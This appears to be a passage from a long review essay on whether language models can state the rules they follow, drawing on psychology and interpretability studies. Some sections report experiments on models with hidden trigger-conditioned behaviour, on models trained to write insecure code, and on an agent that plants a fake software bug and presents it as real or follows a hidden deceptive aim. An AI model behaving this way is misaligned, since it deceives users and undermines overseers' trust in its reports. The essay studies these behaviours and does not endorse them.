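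In *Implicit Learning of Artificial Grammars* (1967), the psychologist Arthur Reber had people memorize strings of letters without telling them that a set of rules, called an artificial grammar, determined which letters could follow which. When he revealed that there were rules and asked people to judge whether new strings followed them, they did much better than chance but could say little about the rules. Reber took this as evidence that they had learned the grammar unconsciously. Loo and colleagues raise the possibility that the models that learned the meaning of "wudsy" similarly use logical rules without being able to express them.

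Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of Dissociable Human Learning Systems*, doubted that such experiments had found unconscious learning, and set two requirements for a fair test. One is that the experimenter must ask about the information people actually used. For example, someone may accept a new string because it contains letter pairs that were common in the old ones. They won't be able to describe the grammar, but only because they didn't use it, so the experimenter should ask about letter pairs instead.

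The other requirement is that the question be at least as sensitive to a person's knowledge as the task is. Suppose someone knows the answer for a quarter of the strings and guesses on the rest. They will get 62.5 percent right, which is clearly better than chance over a few hundred strings. Yet if the experimenter asks them to describe the rules, they may be too unsure to answer. A multiple-choice question might reveal what they know.

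Shanks and St. John wrote about consciousness, but their requirements also apply to the simpler question of whether a model can state its rule.

### GPT-3 and the hidden rules

Sherburn and colleagues finished most of their work on ArticulateRules by June 2023, so their results are for models that are now old. The dataset has 29 types of rule, such as "starts with the word W" or "contains the word W and a digit". In the version they used for fine-tuning, each problem gives the model 32 labelled strings and one more to label. W changes from problem to problem, so the model has to work it out from the labelled strings.

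The researchers test whether the model can state the rule by showing it labelled strings again and telling it that the pattern is simple and can be explained in plain English. In the multiple-choice version, the model chooses between two descriptions, only one of which fits the strings. In the free-form version, it writes its own description.

GPT-3 at first classified strings with over 90 percent accuracy for only five of the 29 rule types. Better prompts and worked examples of reasoning didn't help much. Sherburn and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 300 solved problems, and it passed 90 percent on 20 types. They kept ten types on which it had made no errors and fine-tuned it on another 500 problems in which they had altered the last string, for example by misspelling a word. After that, it classified over 90 percent of both ordinary and altered strings correctly for all ten types.

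When asked to write down the rule, this model failed in all 200 attempts. GPT-4 graded the answers, and in a separate check it agreed with a human grader about 95 percent of the time.

Next, they trained the model on correct descriptions and tested it only on types of rule left out of this training. They trained separate models for choosing and for writing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each type.

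| Rule | Chose correctly before this training | Chose correctly after | Wrote correctly after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains W at least a set number of times | 77.3 | 97.0 | 0 |
| Contains W | 59.7 | 95.2 | 5 |
| Contains W and another given word | 83.7 | 94.6 | 0 |
| Does not contain W | 16.5 | 91.7 | 0 |
| Repeats W and contains another given word | 64.5 | 85.8 | 0 |
| Contains W and a digit | 68.2 | 76.0 | 15 |
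| Starts with W | 32.4 | 74.1 | 0 |
| Does not start with W | 8.3 | 72.9 | 0 |
| Ends with W | 44.2 | 57.2 | 0 |
| Contains W and another given word in sorted order | 81.1 | 49.6 | 40 |

The average score for choosing the rule rose from 54 to 79 percent, but the score for writing it stayed at zero for seven of the ten rule types. More varied wordings and worked reasoning made no clear difference, although Sherburn and colleagues tried these only on the simplest rule, with 20 problems each time.

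Before the extra training, the model chose the correct description only 8 and 17 percent of the time on the two rules that contain "not". This is far worse than chance, so it must have consistently chosen the wrong description. Sherburn and colleagues warn that a model may choose the description that most resembles the strings, in which case even a good score is weak evidence that it can identify the rule it applies.

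### Whether GPT-3 had learned the intended rules

Shanks and St. John's first requirement implies that asking GPT-3 for the intended rule is fair only if GPT-3 applied that rule. Its high accuracy on altered strings is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because it was trained on the same kinds of alteration. Sherburn and colleagues also trained versions without one kind of alteration. When the omitted kind was formatting marks, as in "\*dog\*", accuracy passed 90 percent on only three of the ten rules. When it was spaces inserted into a word, accuracy passed 90 percent on six. The model had often learned something slightly different from the intended rule.

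Sherburn and colleagues read hundreds of GPT-3's statements of the rules and found none that differed from the intended rule but still described what the model did. If these statements had accurately described a slightly different rule that GPT-3 was applying, some of them should have matched its answers.

Many of the wrong statements contained part of the rule. For the rule "ends with 'sharp'", the model wrote that the string contains "sharp" and a noun. For a rule that excluded the word "suffix", it wrote that the string contains "suffix" and a word starting with "s". In both cases it identified the key word but not how the rule used it. A score of zero does not reflect this partial knowledge, so the free-form test does not meet the second requirement.

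The training on descriptions may also have been too narrow. It included 500 examples but at most nine types of rule, none of which was correct in the test. When the rule was that a string contained both "oh" and "soft", the model added that they had to be in alphabetical order, a condition it had probably learned from another rule in its training.

### Whether fine-tuning did the damage

In the first two rounds of fine-tuning, the right answer was always "True" or "False". Sherburn and colleagues suggest that this training may have done little more than attach a simple classifier to GPT-3's final activations. The model would then have no way to describe what the classifier does. They didn't test this explanation.

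GPT-3 was already bad at stating rules before fine-tuning. With 64 labelled strings in the prompt, it described the rule correctly in 7 of 96 attempts, even on the three rules it classified best. If fine-tuning had not changed this success rate, the chance of 200 failures in a row would be less than one in a million. Fine-tuning may therefore have made it worse, but the two tests are hard to compare because they used different rules and prompts.

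Training on descriptions also got the model to write full sentences about the strings, but most of those sentences were wrong. A habit of answering "True" or "False" therefore can't explain all of the failures. A better test would give the model the same rules before and after it learned to classify, along with unrelated questions that need an answer in words.

GPT-4 did much better without any fine-tuning. It described the rule correctly 71.9 percent of the time and always picked the correct description when given two options. These figures also cover only the three rules it classified best, on which it labelled every ordinary string and 93.1 percent of the altered ones correctly. If the multiple-choice test is fair, GPT-4 could report all three of the rules it applied. But the labelled strings were still in the prompt when it chose, so it could have worked out the description from them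 without drawing on whatever it had used to classify strings.

GPT-4's advantage may come from a general skill at connecting descriptions with labels. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) tests the reverse, whether models can apply a concept given to them in words. Models with up to three billion parameters performed at chance even when the concept was a simple mechanical rule. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the best prompt usually combined a name, a definition, an explanation and examples. Adding the examples made little difference, although the researchers had thought they might convey something that words could not.

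### Models that put their training into words

A model fine-tuned on short answers can sometimes still state what it learned. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements about five unnamed cities. A typical statement gives the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney. No statement identifies the city, and every known city mentioned is at least 2,000 kilometres from it. The model named the right city 56 percent of the time, with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning.

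They also trained GPT-3.5 to predict the outputs of 19 arithmetic functions with meaningless names. It could then write correct definitions for most of the simple ones, such as *x* + 14. In another run it learned functions with unusual constants, such as *x* + 883, so it wasn't just recognizing functions it had often seen.

GPT-3.5 struggled to define more complicated functions, and did even worse when the functions had no names. To test unnamed functions, Treutlein and colleagues trained it on outputs from two functions, with one of the two chosen at random each time. It reproduced the mixture of outputs almost perfectly, but did poorly, though better than chance, at picking the two functions from a list. This is a fairly clear case of a model applying a pattern that it can barely report. Trouble finding the words can't be the reason, because the model only had to choose from the options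 given.

Treutlein and colleagues trained models on single flips of biased coins that landed heads 70 or 80 percent of the time. The models were not very accurate when asked for a coin's bias, but those trained on an 80 percent coin assigned more probability to the answer "0.8" than those trained on a 70 percent coin did. The researchers could identify a model's coin from these probabilities alone in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all eight for GPT-4. A less sensitive test, based only on the models' written answers, would have underestimated what they could report.

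The city task also produced a hint of the opposite failure. The models predicted distances to faraway cities with an average error of 283 kilometres, but did worse on cities less than 2,000 kilometres away. A model that can identify City 50337 as Paris should have no trouble with nearby cities. Treutlein and colleagues think the models did worse because they had never produced short distances in training.

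Their results seem to contradict those from ArticulateRules, but the models learned different things in the two experiments. City 50337 is always Paris, so fine-tuning can link an unfamiliar name to a concept the model already has. In ArticulateRules the key word keeps changing, so fine-tuning has to teach a way of finding that word and checking its position. Naming a familiar concept is plausibly easier for a model than describing a new skill. Unlike GPT-3, GPT-3.5 had also learned to answer users' questions before this fine-tuning, and its fine-tuning used far more examples.

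Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found some evidence for a link to an existing concept. In Google's Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuning often had about the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the activations. But when they trained small add-ons in every layer, the model learned almost nothing it could report about the cities or the functions. Training an add-on in a single well-chosen layer worked better, probably because it was less likely to overfit the training examples.

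### Models that describe their habits

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) found that models can also describe general habits they picked up in training. They fine-tuned models on choices between a risky option and a safe one, without labelling either as risky. The models trained to take the risky option described themselves as risk-seeking.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments with openly available models. A model trained on risky choices gave a fitting description of itself every time. One trained to write insecure code did so 82 to 85 percent of the time, depending on the fine-tuning method. Other models were trained on a game in which they had to get their partner to say a secret word without saying it first. They gave fitting answers about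 the word 66 to 72 percent of the time when it was "ring", and 56 to 68 percent when it was "spring".

The perfect score for risk is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it appears. One question asked for a one-word answer to "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" Training that makes everything connected with risk more likely would produce both risky choices and the answer "risk", even if the model had no information about its own choices. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced nearly all of the self-descriptions by adding one fixed vector to the untrained model's activations, which fits this explanation. The model's stated rule still matches the rule it applies, but perhaps only because both have the same cause.

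A habit that depends on a condition is a harder test of whether a model can state its own rule. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to take risks when a trigger appeared in the prompt and to avoid them otherwise. It got nearly all new choices right, but when asked whether it had such a trigger, it did worse than the original model, which had never learned the habit. Betley and colleagues had better results with their own models, so this isn't a general limit. Weak learning doesn't explain Gemma's failure, though, because it applied the rule almost perfectly.

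### Explanations that are only plausible

Even a correct explanation may be a guess. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40 percent of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12 percent the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with common-sense theories about what usually causes it, so an outside observer could offer the same explanation. Claude's account of carrying the one in 36 + 59 may have a similar origin.

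Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, designed an experiment in which common sense is no help. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each of them random weights between −100 and 100 for five features of the options. The decision-maker always chooses the option with the higher total of

weight × value of the feature,

added up over the five features. A Macbeth with a weight of 60 for ceiling height and −30 for floor area would like small flats with high ceilings.

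The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing the models the weights. They then estimated the weights behind the models' new choices and, in separate queries, asked the models how heavily they weighted each feature. The table gives the correlations between the estimated and reported weights, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
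|---|---|---|
| Intended weights and weights the model applied | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights the model reported and weights it applied | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights the original model reported and weights the trained model applied | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reported and applied, after training in accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models serve as a comparison, like Nisbett and Wilson's outside observers. Their reports were based only on common sense and were nearly useless, so the trained models must have drawn on something they had learned from the choices.

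A correlation of 0.54 is still far from full knowledge. If both sets of weights were normally distributed around zero, a model with this correlation would correctly report whether it gives a feature a positive or negative weight about 68 percent of the time. After training in reporting, this would rise to about 77 percent. The best human result is slightly higher, with a correlation of about 0.80 in one study.

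Plunkett and colleagues come closest to meeting both of Shanks and St. John's requirements. They ask the models about the same weights that they estimate from the models' choices, and a numerical scale can detect partial knowledge. But they can't tell whether the models introspect when they answer. Fine-tuning on the choices may also have made the models more likely to give matching reports, as it may have done with risk.

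Training in reporting also helped with decision-makers the models had never seen, raising GPT-4o's correlation from 0.46 to 0.71. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the models had only their ordinary ideas about what such a character would want and could use them both to choose and to report. The training may have taught them to turn those ideas into numbers more accurately.

### Playing well without the rule

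Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in a text game called Hero's Journey. In four of its eight tasks, the player has to find the right item, such as the weapon that defeats a guardian. A hidden rule determines the weapon from the guardian's class and role, and the player can infer the rule from accounts of earlier adventures. In the other four tasks, the hidden rule determines what extra step to take, such as drinking a potion, and when.

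Players who don't know the rule can still win by trying every possibility, so the score for play multiplies the success rate by the efficiency of the successful games. If there are *n* possibilities and the player succeeds on attempt *t*,

efficiency = (*n*/*t* − 1) / (*n* − 1).

With five possible weapons, a player scores 1 for succeeding on the first attempt, 0.375 for succeeding on the second, and 0 for needing all five. Zheng and colleagues also asked each player to describe the rule and rated the description as wrong, partly right or right.

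Across six models and eight tasks, scores for play and scores for describing the rule had a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.85 for people. This suggests that models depend less on rules they can state, but the two figures aren't quite comparable. Only seven people took part, and they tried one version of each task, while each model's scores are averages over 20 versions. On the tasks with an extra step, the correlation for models was only 0.36, which could be due to chance.

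The table gives average scores on three of the weapon tasks, with descriptions rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Hidden rule | GPT-5.4-mini: play | GPT-5.4-mini: description | Gemini 3.1 Flash: play | Gemini 3.1 Flash: description | People: play | People: description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class sets the size, role sets the colour | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Class sets the size, except for one role | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
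| Class decides whether role sets the size or the colour | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Gemini's results on the second task suggest that it applied a rule it did not state, but reusing weapons from the examples could also produce fairly good results. If the examples contain three different weapons and one is right, choosing among them at random succeeds a third of the time. Adding examples can make this strategy less successful by introducing more weapons to choose from.

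Zheng and colleagues found signs of such copying when they varied the number of examples they gave GPT-5.4-mini and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. On the third task, the models' scores for play peaked when there were too few examples to work out the rule, and fell when there were enough. The scores rose and fell with the success expected from random copying. A model that plays this way has no hidden rule to report, so a request for the rule does not meet Shanks and St. John's first requirement.

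GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.93 on the first task, and it can't have done so by copying, because the right combination of size and colour never appeared in the examples. It played better than people did but described the rule less well. This is the study's strongest evidence that a model can apply a rule better than it can state it, though the model's descriptions were still often at least partly right. People lost some points for mistyping names or going to the wrong place, so their lower score for play doesn't mean they understood the rule less well.

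### Categories in the activations

A researcher can also look for unstated knowledge in a model's activations. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, studied how six small models represent numbers. The farther apart two numbers are, the farther apart their activations generally are. But in the middle layers of every model, the activations for numbers on opposite sides of 10 were farther apart than the difference between the numbers alone would predict. Cacioli found no such jump at 15, or between cold and hot temperatures.

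Cacioli then asked the models whether numbers had one digit or two. Only two of the six switched answers near the correct boundary. Google's Gemma-2-9B switched exactly at 10, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B at 11 or 12.

Of the other four models, only the question-answering version of Llama-3-8B is a reasonably clean example of knowledge that a model can't report. It compared numbers almost perfectly, and its answers about digits changed gradually with the size of the number but never switched from one category to the other. Another model had no training in answering questions, so its answers were uninformative. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini was at chance even when asked which of two numbers was larger, so it probably couldn't handle the format. Mistral-7B mostly chose the option in one particular position.

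It's also doubtful that the jump at 10 is a category in the relevant sense. Numbers from 10 up have an extra character, and Cacioli attributes the jump to how they are written rather than to knowledge of categories. The models may never use the jump to decide whether a number has one digit or two. Cacioli shifted Llama's activations in the direction that separates the two groups. The shift changed Llama's confidence in comparing numbers a good deal when made in an early layer, but it had almost no effect in the middle and later layers, where the separation was clearest.

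## Whether reporting a rule and using it run on separate pathways

Some models break rules they have stated correctly, and others follow rules they can't put into words. It is tempting to conclude that a model states rules through one pathway and applies them through another. The argument runs as follows:

1. The model's correct statement shows that it has the rule.
2. Its answers come from something other than that rule.
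3. Differences in difficulty, wording and length don't explain why it states the rule correctly but applies it badly.
4. Therefore, it states and applies rules through separate pathways.

A model can state a rule correctly without having a rule it could use. GPT-4o could have reproduced the definition of an ABAB rhyme scheme from memory. If it had only memorized a sentence, it had no rule that a second pathway could have failed to use. On the graded-strength account, a model can also have a rule that is too weak to be applied when something else competes with it. A correct statement is better evidence of a usable rule when the model has to work out the rule from examples, as GPT-4 did with the "wudsy" objects, but in that experiment its statements and labels mostly agreed.

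Researchers need a rival rule that predicts a model's answers to show that those answers come from something other than the rule it stated. A good example is Gemma2 27B's tendency to choose buttons it had already pressed. Many other failures look more like slips, misread images or different interpretations of the question.

A difference in difficulty is even harder to rule out, because stating a rule and applying it are different tasks. A model can define Pareto optimality in a sentence, but it needs many steps to write a payoff table with a given number of Pareto-optimal outcomes. When Munakata and Yerys asked three-year-olds a question that contained the same conflict as the card they had to sort, the gap between knowing and doing largely disappeared. Researchers have seldom matched the two tasks this closely for language models.

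Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion that reporting a rule and using it run on separate pathways is vague. Activations that lead to different words must differ somewhere, so the pathways to any two different answers have separated by the time the model produces them. The important question is how early they separate. If a model stores a rule twice, once for reporting and once for use, changing one copy should affect only the report or only the use. If it stores the rule once and reads it in two ways, changing the stored rule should affect both, while a change further along one pathway should affect only one. Experimenters can test for these arrangements by altering the activations, but can rarely distinguish them from behaviour alone.

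### The split-brain claim

Zhang, who asked models to compare 9.9 with 9.11, thinks the pathways for explaining and executing a procedure are separate throughout. He calls this "computational split-brain syndrome", after neurological conditions in which systems in the brain fail to coordinate, and he gives three causes. First, a model starts from a single vector for each word or number fragment, which averages over all its uses. LLaMA2-7B-chat, for example, continued "9.11 is a" with words such as "day" and "tragedy", but "9.9 is a" with "number" and "decimal". Second, the parts of the network that must calculate results can't multiply exactly, so they store patterns instead. Third, training a model to predict the next word doesn't require its explanation of a method to guide its calculations.

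Only the last of these causes involves separate pathways for reporting a rule and using it. A model with a single pathway would still get products wrong if it couldn't multiply exactly, and it could still misunderstand a question by reading 9.11 as a date.

Zhang's geometric evidence relies on t-SNE, which plots points from a space with thousands of dimensions in two dimensions. It is designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours, at the expense of preserving larger distances. If explanations form one cluster in the plot and calculations form another, the model's activations very likely differ between the two kinds of prompt. But the sizes of the clusters and the gap between them mean little, and both can change with the t-SNE settings.

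The clusters may also form simply because a request to explain a method differs from a request for a calculation in its wording, its length and the kind of answer it calls for. Recipes and restaurant reviews would probably form separate clusters too, even in a model that used the same knowledge of food for both. Explanations and calculations could share the few directions that encode the rule and still appear far apart in a plot because their activations differ in other ways. Zhang acknowledges that the projections may miss relevant structure. A plot also shows only where activations lie, not how they affect the answers, so testing whether the pathways are separate requires changing the activations and seeing which answers change.

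### Changing a reported colour without changing the conclusion

Steele, Wen and Han (2026) did this in a small experiment in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, a larger study of how models track what is true in reality, in a painting or in someone's beliefs. They gave Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, an object's colour and a rule that assigned blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. The model then had to give either the colour or the recipient. Without interference, it applied the rule perfectly.

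Their method, Distributed Alignment Search, copies part of an activation from one prompt into another. Suppose that the original prompt mentions a blue object and the donor prompt a red one. The new activation is

*h* + *P*(*d* − *h*),

where *h* is the original activation, *d* is the donor's, and *P* keeps only the component that lies in a chosen subspace. A search procedure adjusts the subspace, without changing the model, until the swap produces the donor's answer as often as possible. Steele and colleagues trained one subspace to change the reported colour and another to change the recipient, and then measured the effect of each on both answers. They repeated the experiment with Falcon3-3B, a model from a different family.

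| Model | Subspace trained to change | Reported colour changed | Recipient changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Colour | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Recipient | 32% | 100% |
| Falcon3-3B | Colour | 100% | 49% |
| Falcon3-3B | Recipient | 29% | 100% |

The Qwen results come close to a double dissociation within a single model and on the same items, which is much better evidence of separate pathways than two models failing at different tasks. The two subspaces also overlap little, with an average cosine of 0.11 on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap).

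The figures of 100 percent are weaker evidence than they look, because the search selected for exactly those effects. The search also did not favour subspaces that both answers share, so it may have found one that changes only the reported colour even if another would change both answers. The experiment therefore shows that each answer can be changed separately, but not that the model has no common representation of the colour.

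The location of the change is a bigger problem. In Qwen, Steele and colleagues altered the activations at layer 34 of 36. They had found that the components most responsible for writing colours into the output are in layers 31 to 33. By layer 34 the model has probably already computed who gets the object, so a new colour comes too late to change the recipient. In Falcon3, altering the colour subspace at layer 13 of 22 also changed the recipient about half the time. We would expect this if the two answers share a representation in the middle of the network and separate towards the end, although the models differ in other ways. Repeating the experiment at every layer of Qwen would show whether the choice of layer explains its result.

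The 32 percent effect on the reported colour is also hard to interpret. To change the recipient, a subspace only has to encode whether the colour belongs to Anna's group or Ben's, which isn't enough to determine the colour. In a related task, swapping a random direction changed Qwen's answer 58 percent of the time. Steele and colleagues give no such baseline for the sorting rule, so almost any swap could have produced part of the 32 or 49 percent. All the figures for the sorting rule come from single runs, and a third model, Pythia-2.8b, couldn't apply the rule at all.

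Other experiments in the same study suggest shared storage. Steele and colleagues altered activations in a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, at the word that carries the value. They compared values the prompt gave directly with values the model had to derive. A subspace trained on one kind of value had 33 to 86 percent as much control over the other kind, depending on the context and the direction of the test.

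Another limitation of the sorting experiment is that it separates two uses of a fact, not the statement of a rule from its application. The rule was in the prompt throughout, and Qwen never had to state it. To extend the result to rules, researchers would need one intervention that changes which rule a model states and another that changes which rule it follows.

### Finding what a model is ready to say

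In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the representations that Anthropic's Claude models can readily put into words, then studied what else the models use them for.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a slight change to an activation in a middle layer would alter the words the model produces, either immediately or later in the text. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over many positions in 1,000 ordinary texts:

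*J* = average of ∂*h*′/∂*h*,

where *h* is the activation in a given layer at one position, and *h*′ is the final-layer activation at the same position or a later one. Multiplying *J* by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next words gives one vector for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary.

The averaging matters because an activation can make "orange" more likely in a particular text for reasons peculiar to that text. If it tends to do so across a thousand unrelated texts, the model is ready to produce the word when it becomes relevant. Only about 25 of these vectors are typically active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that such small combinations can produce. The J-space accounts for less than 10 percent of the variation in the model's activations.

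When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens just before the answer. They replaced the vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", and the model said "Rugby". They then divided the representations of various concepts into a J-space part, which held 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and a remainder. With both parts scaled to the same size, swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the remainder.

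The lens is designed to find words that a model can say, so its vectors should affect what the model says. More surprisingly, they also affect reasoning about things the model never mentions. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the lens although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" vector with the "ant" vector changed the answer to 6. Similar swaps worked on 70 percent of 50 two-step questions.

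The vector for "spider" might partly encode the number 8, in which case swapping it would change the answer directly without affecting any reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by also swapping the answers. Swaps of the unspoken animal took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model used the animal to find the number.

In another test, with 90 questions, the researchers identified the unspoken step without using the lens. Swapping the J-space part of the step's representation changed the answer in 61 percent of cases, and swapping the rest changed it in 28 percent. When they swapped the rest but held the J-space fixed, the answer changed in 6 percent of cases, so the rest of the representation had most of its effect through the J-space.

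They also traced how Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens's top result was 21 in earlier layers, then 42, and finally 49 in later ones. Further interventions confirmed that the model used these intermediate values in that order. Zhang's account, in which a network matches a whole calculation to a stored result, therefore can't be right for this model, though the model could still look up the result of each step.

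### Deliberate and automatic uses of the same knowledge

The experiments most relevant to separate pathways use the same piece of knowledge for several tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language that the text never named. They replaced the language's vector with another language's, but only in the words of the question. The table shows the results of replacing "Spanish" with "French".

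| Task | Original answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage switches language, after a French sentence is added | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar across eight passages. Naming the language and choosing an author depended on the same representation, so the model's report and its reasoning went wrong together. But the model still wrote good Spanish and could still spot the French sentence. Report and deliberate reasoning seem to share a representation that more automatic processing doesn't need, so the division here is not between saying and doing.

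The swap left the passage unchanged, though, and every word of the passage was evidence that the text should continue in Spanish. Continuing in Spanish may have been so easy that changing one representation in the question made no difference. A similar experiment with line lengths partly answers this objection. Sonnet 4.5 was given text with line breaks at a regular width and had to continue it, state the number of characters in a line, or give the first letter of that number. When it continued the text, it broke lines in about the right place without any numbers appearing in the lens. When it needed the number for an answer, numbers appeared, and swapping those in the forties for those in the sixties changed "46" to "65" and the first letter from F to S. The same swap had no effect on the line breaks, but there were no active numbers to swap in that case, so the absence of numbers is more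 informative than the swap's lack of effect.

This helps explain how a model can follow a rule that it isn't ready to state. Sonnet 4.5 correctly chose an adjective as the next word of one passage, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the lens. When the model was asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared while it read the same passage. It used the grammatical category both times, but represented the category's name in the J-space only when the task required it. GPT-3, which couldn't describe the rules for labelling strings, may have lacked a way to get from using a rule to representing it in words.

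A model might also state one rule and apply another because a well-practised routine produces its answers without any influence from the stated rule. The two parallel calculations behind Claude's answer to 36 + 59 might be such a routine. In other experiments, Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping number words worked poorly. They say the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may simply represent numbers badly.

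These findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Steele and colleagues. In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space acts as a workspace from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the network, after which it mainly represents the next word. Steele and colleagues changed the colour in Qwen at layer 34 of 36, which is 94 percent of the way through. If Qwen has a similar layout, they made the change after the part of the network where report and reasoning would have shared the colour.

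### Suppressing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active vectors at every position over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for words that the model was likely to output next, so that they wouldn't just block its answer. When they did this over the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5 went from nearly perfect to nearly always wrong on two-step questions. It also did worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 normally does at analogies, translation, summaries, trivia and sonnets, and at decoding a cipher that shifts each letter.

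The model still wrote fluently, and it could still answer multiple-choice exam questions, judge whether a text was positive or negative, find an answer in a passage, and tell whether a sentence was grammatical. Most of its next-word predictions in ordinary text stayed the same. Its performance on maths word problems fell less when it wrote out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps held intermediate results that would otherwise have had to be in the J-space.

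This is a dissociation in only one direction, so the impaired tasks may just be harder than the spared ones. Most of the impaired tasks require the model to produce its own answer, while most of the spared ones require it to choose between a few options or find something in the text it is given. A network that was weaker overall might lose the ability to produce answers first. The case for a separate automatic system would be stronger if another intervention left Sonnet 4.5 able to name the language of a Spanish passage but unable to continue it.

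Gurnee and colleagues interpret the J-space through global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed and Stanislas Dehaene and others later developed into a model of brain activity. On this theory, many specialized processes run in parallel without our awareness, and information becomes conscious when a shared workspace makes it available to many of them. They don't claim that language models reproduce every part of this process. The brain's workspace depends on signals that circulate between regions, whereas a language model passes each activation through its layers once. Gurnee and colleagues also take no position on whether models have experiences.

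Two limitations of the lens matter particularly for rules. It has vectors only for single words and fragments, so it can miss an idea that takes several words to express. It also lists concepts without showing how they fit together. The rules "contains a digit" and "starts with a digit" would probably produce many of the same words in the lens, so a researcher could not easily use it to tell which rule the model held.

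### Training a model to reflect when interrupted

If a model speaks and deliberates with the same representations, teaching it what to say about a situation should change how it handles that situation. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 begin thousands of tasks, mostly multi-step agent tasks, then interrupted it partway with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce good answers, they showed the model 20 principles from Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. They then removed the principles and fine-tuned the model only on its answers, without training it to complete the tasks more honestly.

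They tested the trained model without interrupting it. In one test, an agent had failed to find a software bug and added one itself, and the model had to continue with a progress report. On a scale from 0 for an open admission to 1 for presenting the fake bug as real, the model's average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In the other test, the model's instructions for a professional role included a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to win larger fees. Its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

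After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the lens while the model read these prompts. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for 176 such words in the bug test, the trained model's score rose from 0.07 back to 0.22, while the original model's stayed at 0.25. In the test with hidden aims, removing 63 vectors raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23. It also raised the original model's score from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the trained model's increase had nothing to do with the training.

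The bug test is good evidence that the training worked largely by adding concepts to the J-space. It's less clear that the model had to learn what to say in those particular situations, because thousands of short essays about honesty might have made it more honest anyway. Attaching the same essays to unrelated tasks would show how much it mattered that they matched the situations. Both tests also measure what the model tells people, which is fairly close to what it practised. A stricter test would check whether it adds fewer fake bugs in the first place.

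### Rejecting an answer and then using it

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, reported cases where models' verdicts had almost no influence on their answers. They gave 12 models logic puzzles that require setting variables to true or false so that every condition holds, along with a proposed solution that broke at least one condition. In separate queries, the models judged whether such proposals were valid. Qwen3-32B rejected all 2,287 invalid proposals when it could write out its working, but adopted all of them when it had to solve the puzzles. The other models adopted between 93 and 100 percent of the proposals they had rejected.

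The perfect record on rejection is limited evidence that the models can check proposals, because the test with written working contained only invalid ones. A model that always said "invalid" would have done just as well. In a separate test on individual conditions, which included both valid and invalid cases, 11 of the models had a balanced accuracy of 67 to 100 percent, where chance is 50 percent. Most of the models therefore had some ability to check a proposal, but not all were reliable.

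The models may also have adopted bad proposals because they never checked them while solving the puzzle. Kawada and Kellis ran similar tests with science problems and let the models write up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) of working. Ten of the 12 models typically used no more than 33 tokens. Gemma-4-31B, which wrote more, adopted 93 percent of wrong proposals when it had to answer briefly. When allowed to write more, it adopted 45 percent in the third of cases where it wrote least and 21 percent in the third where it wrote most. A model that skips the check can adopt a wrong proposal whether or not checking and answering run on separate pathways.

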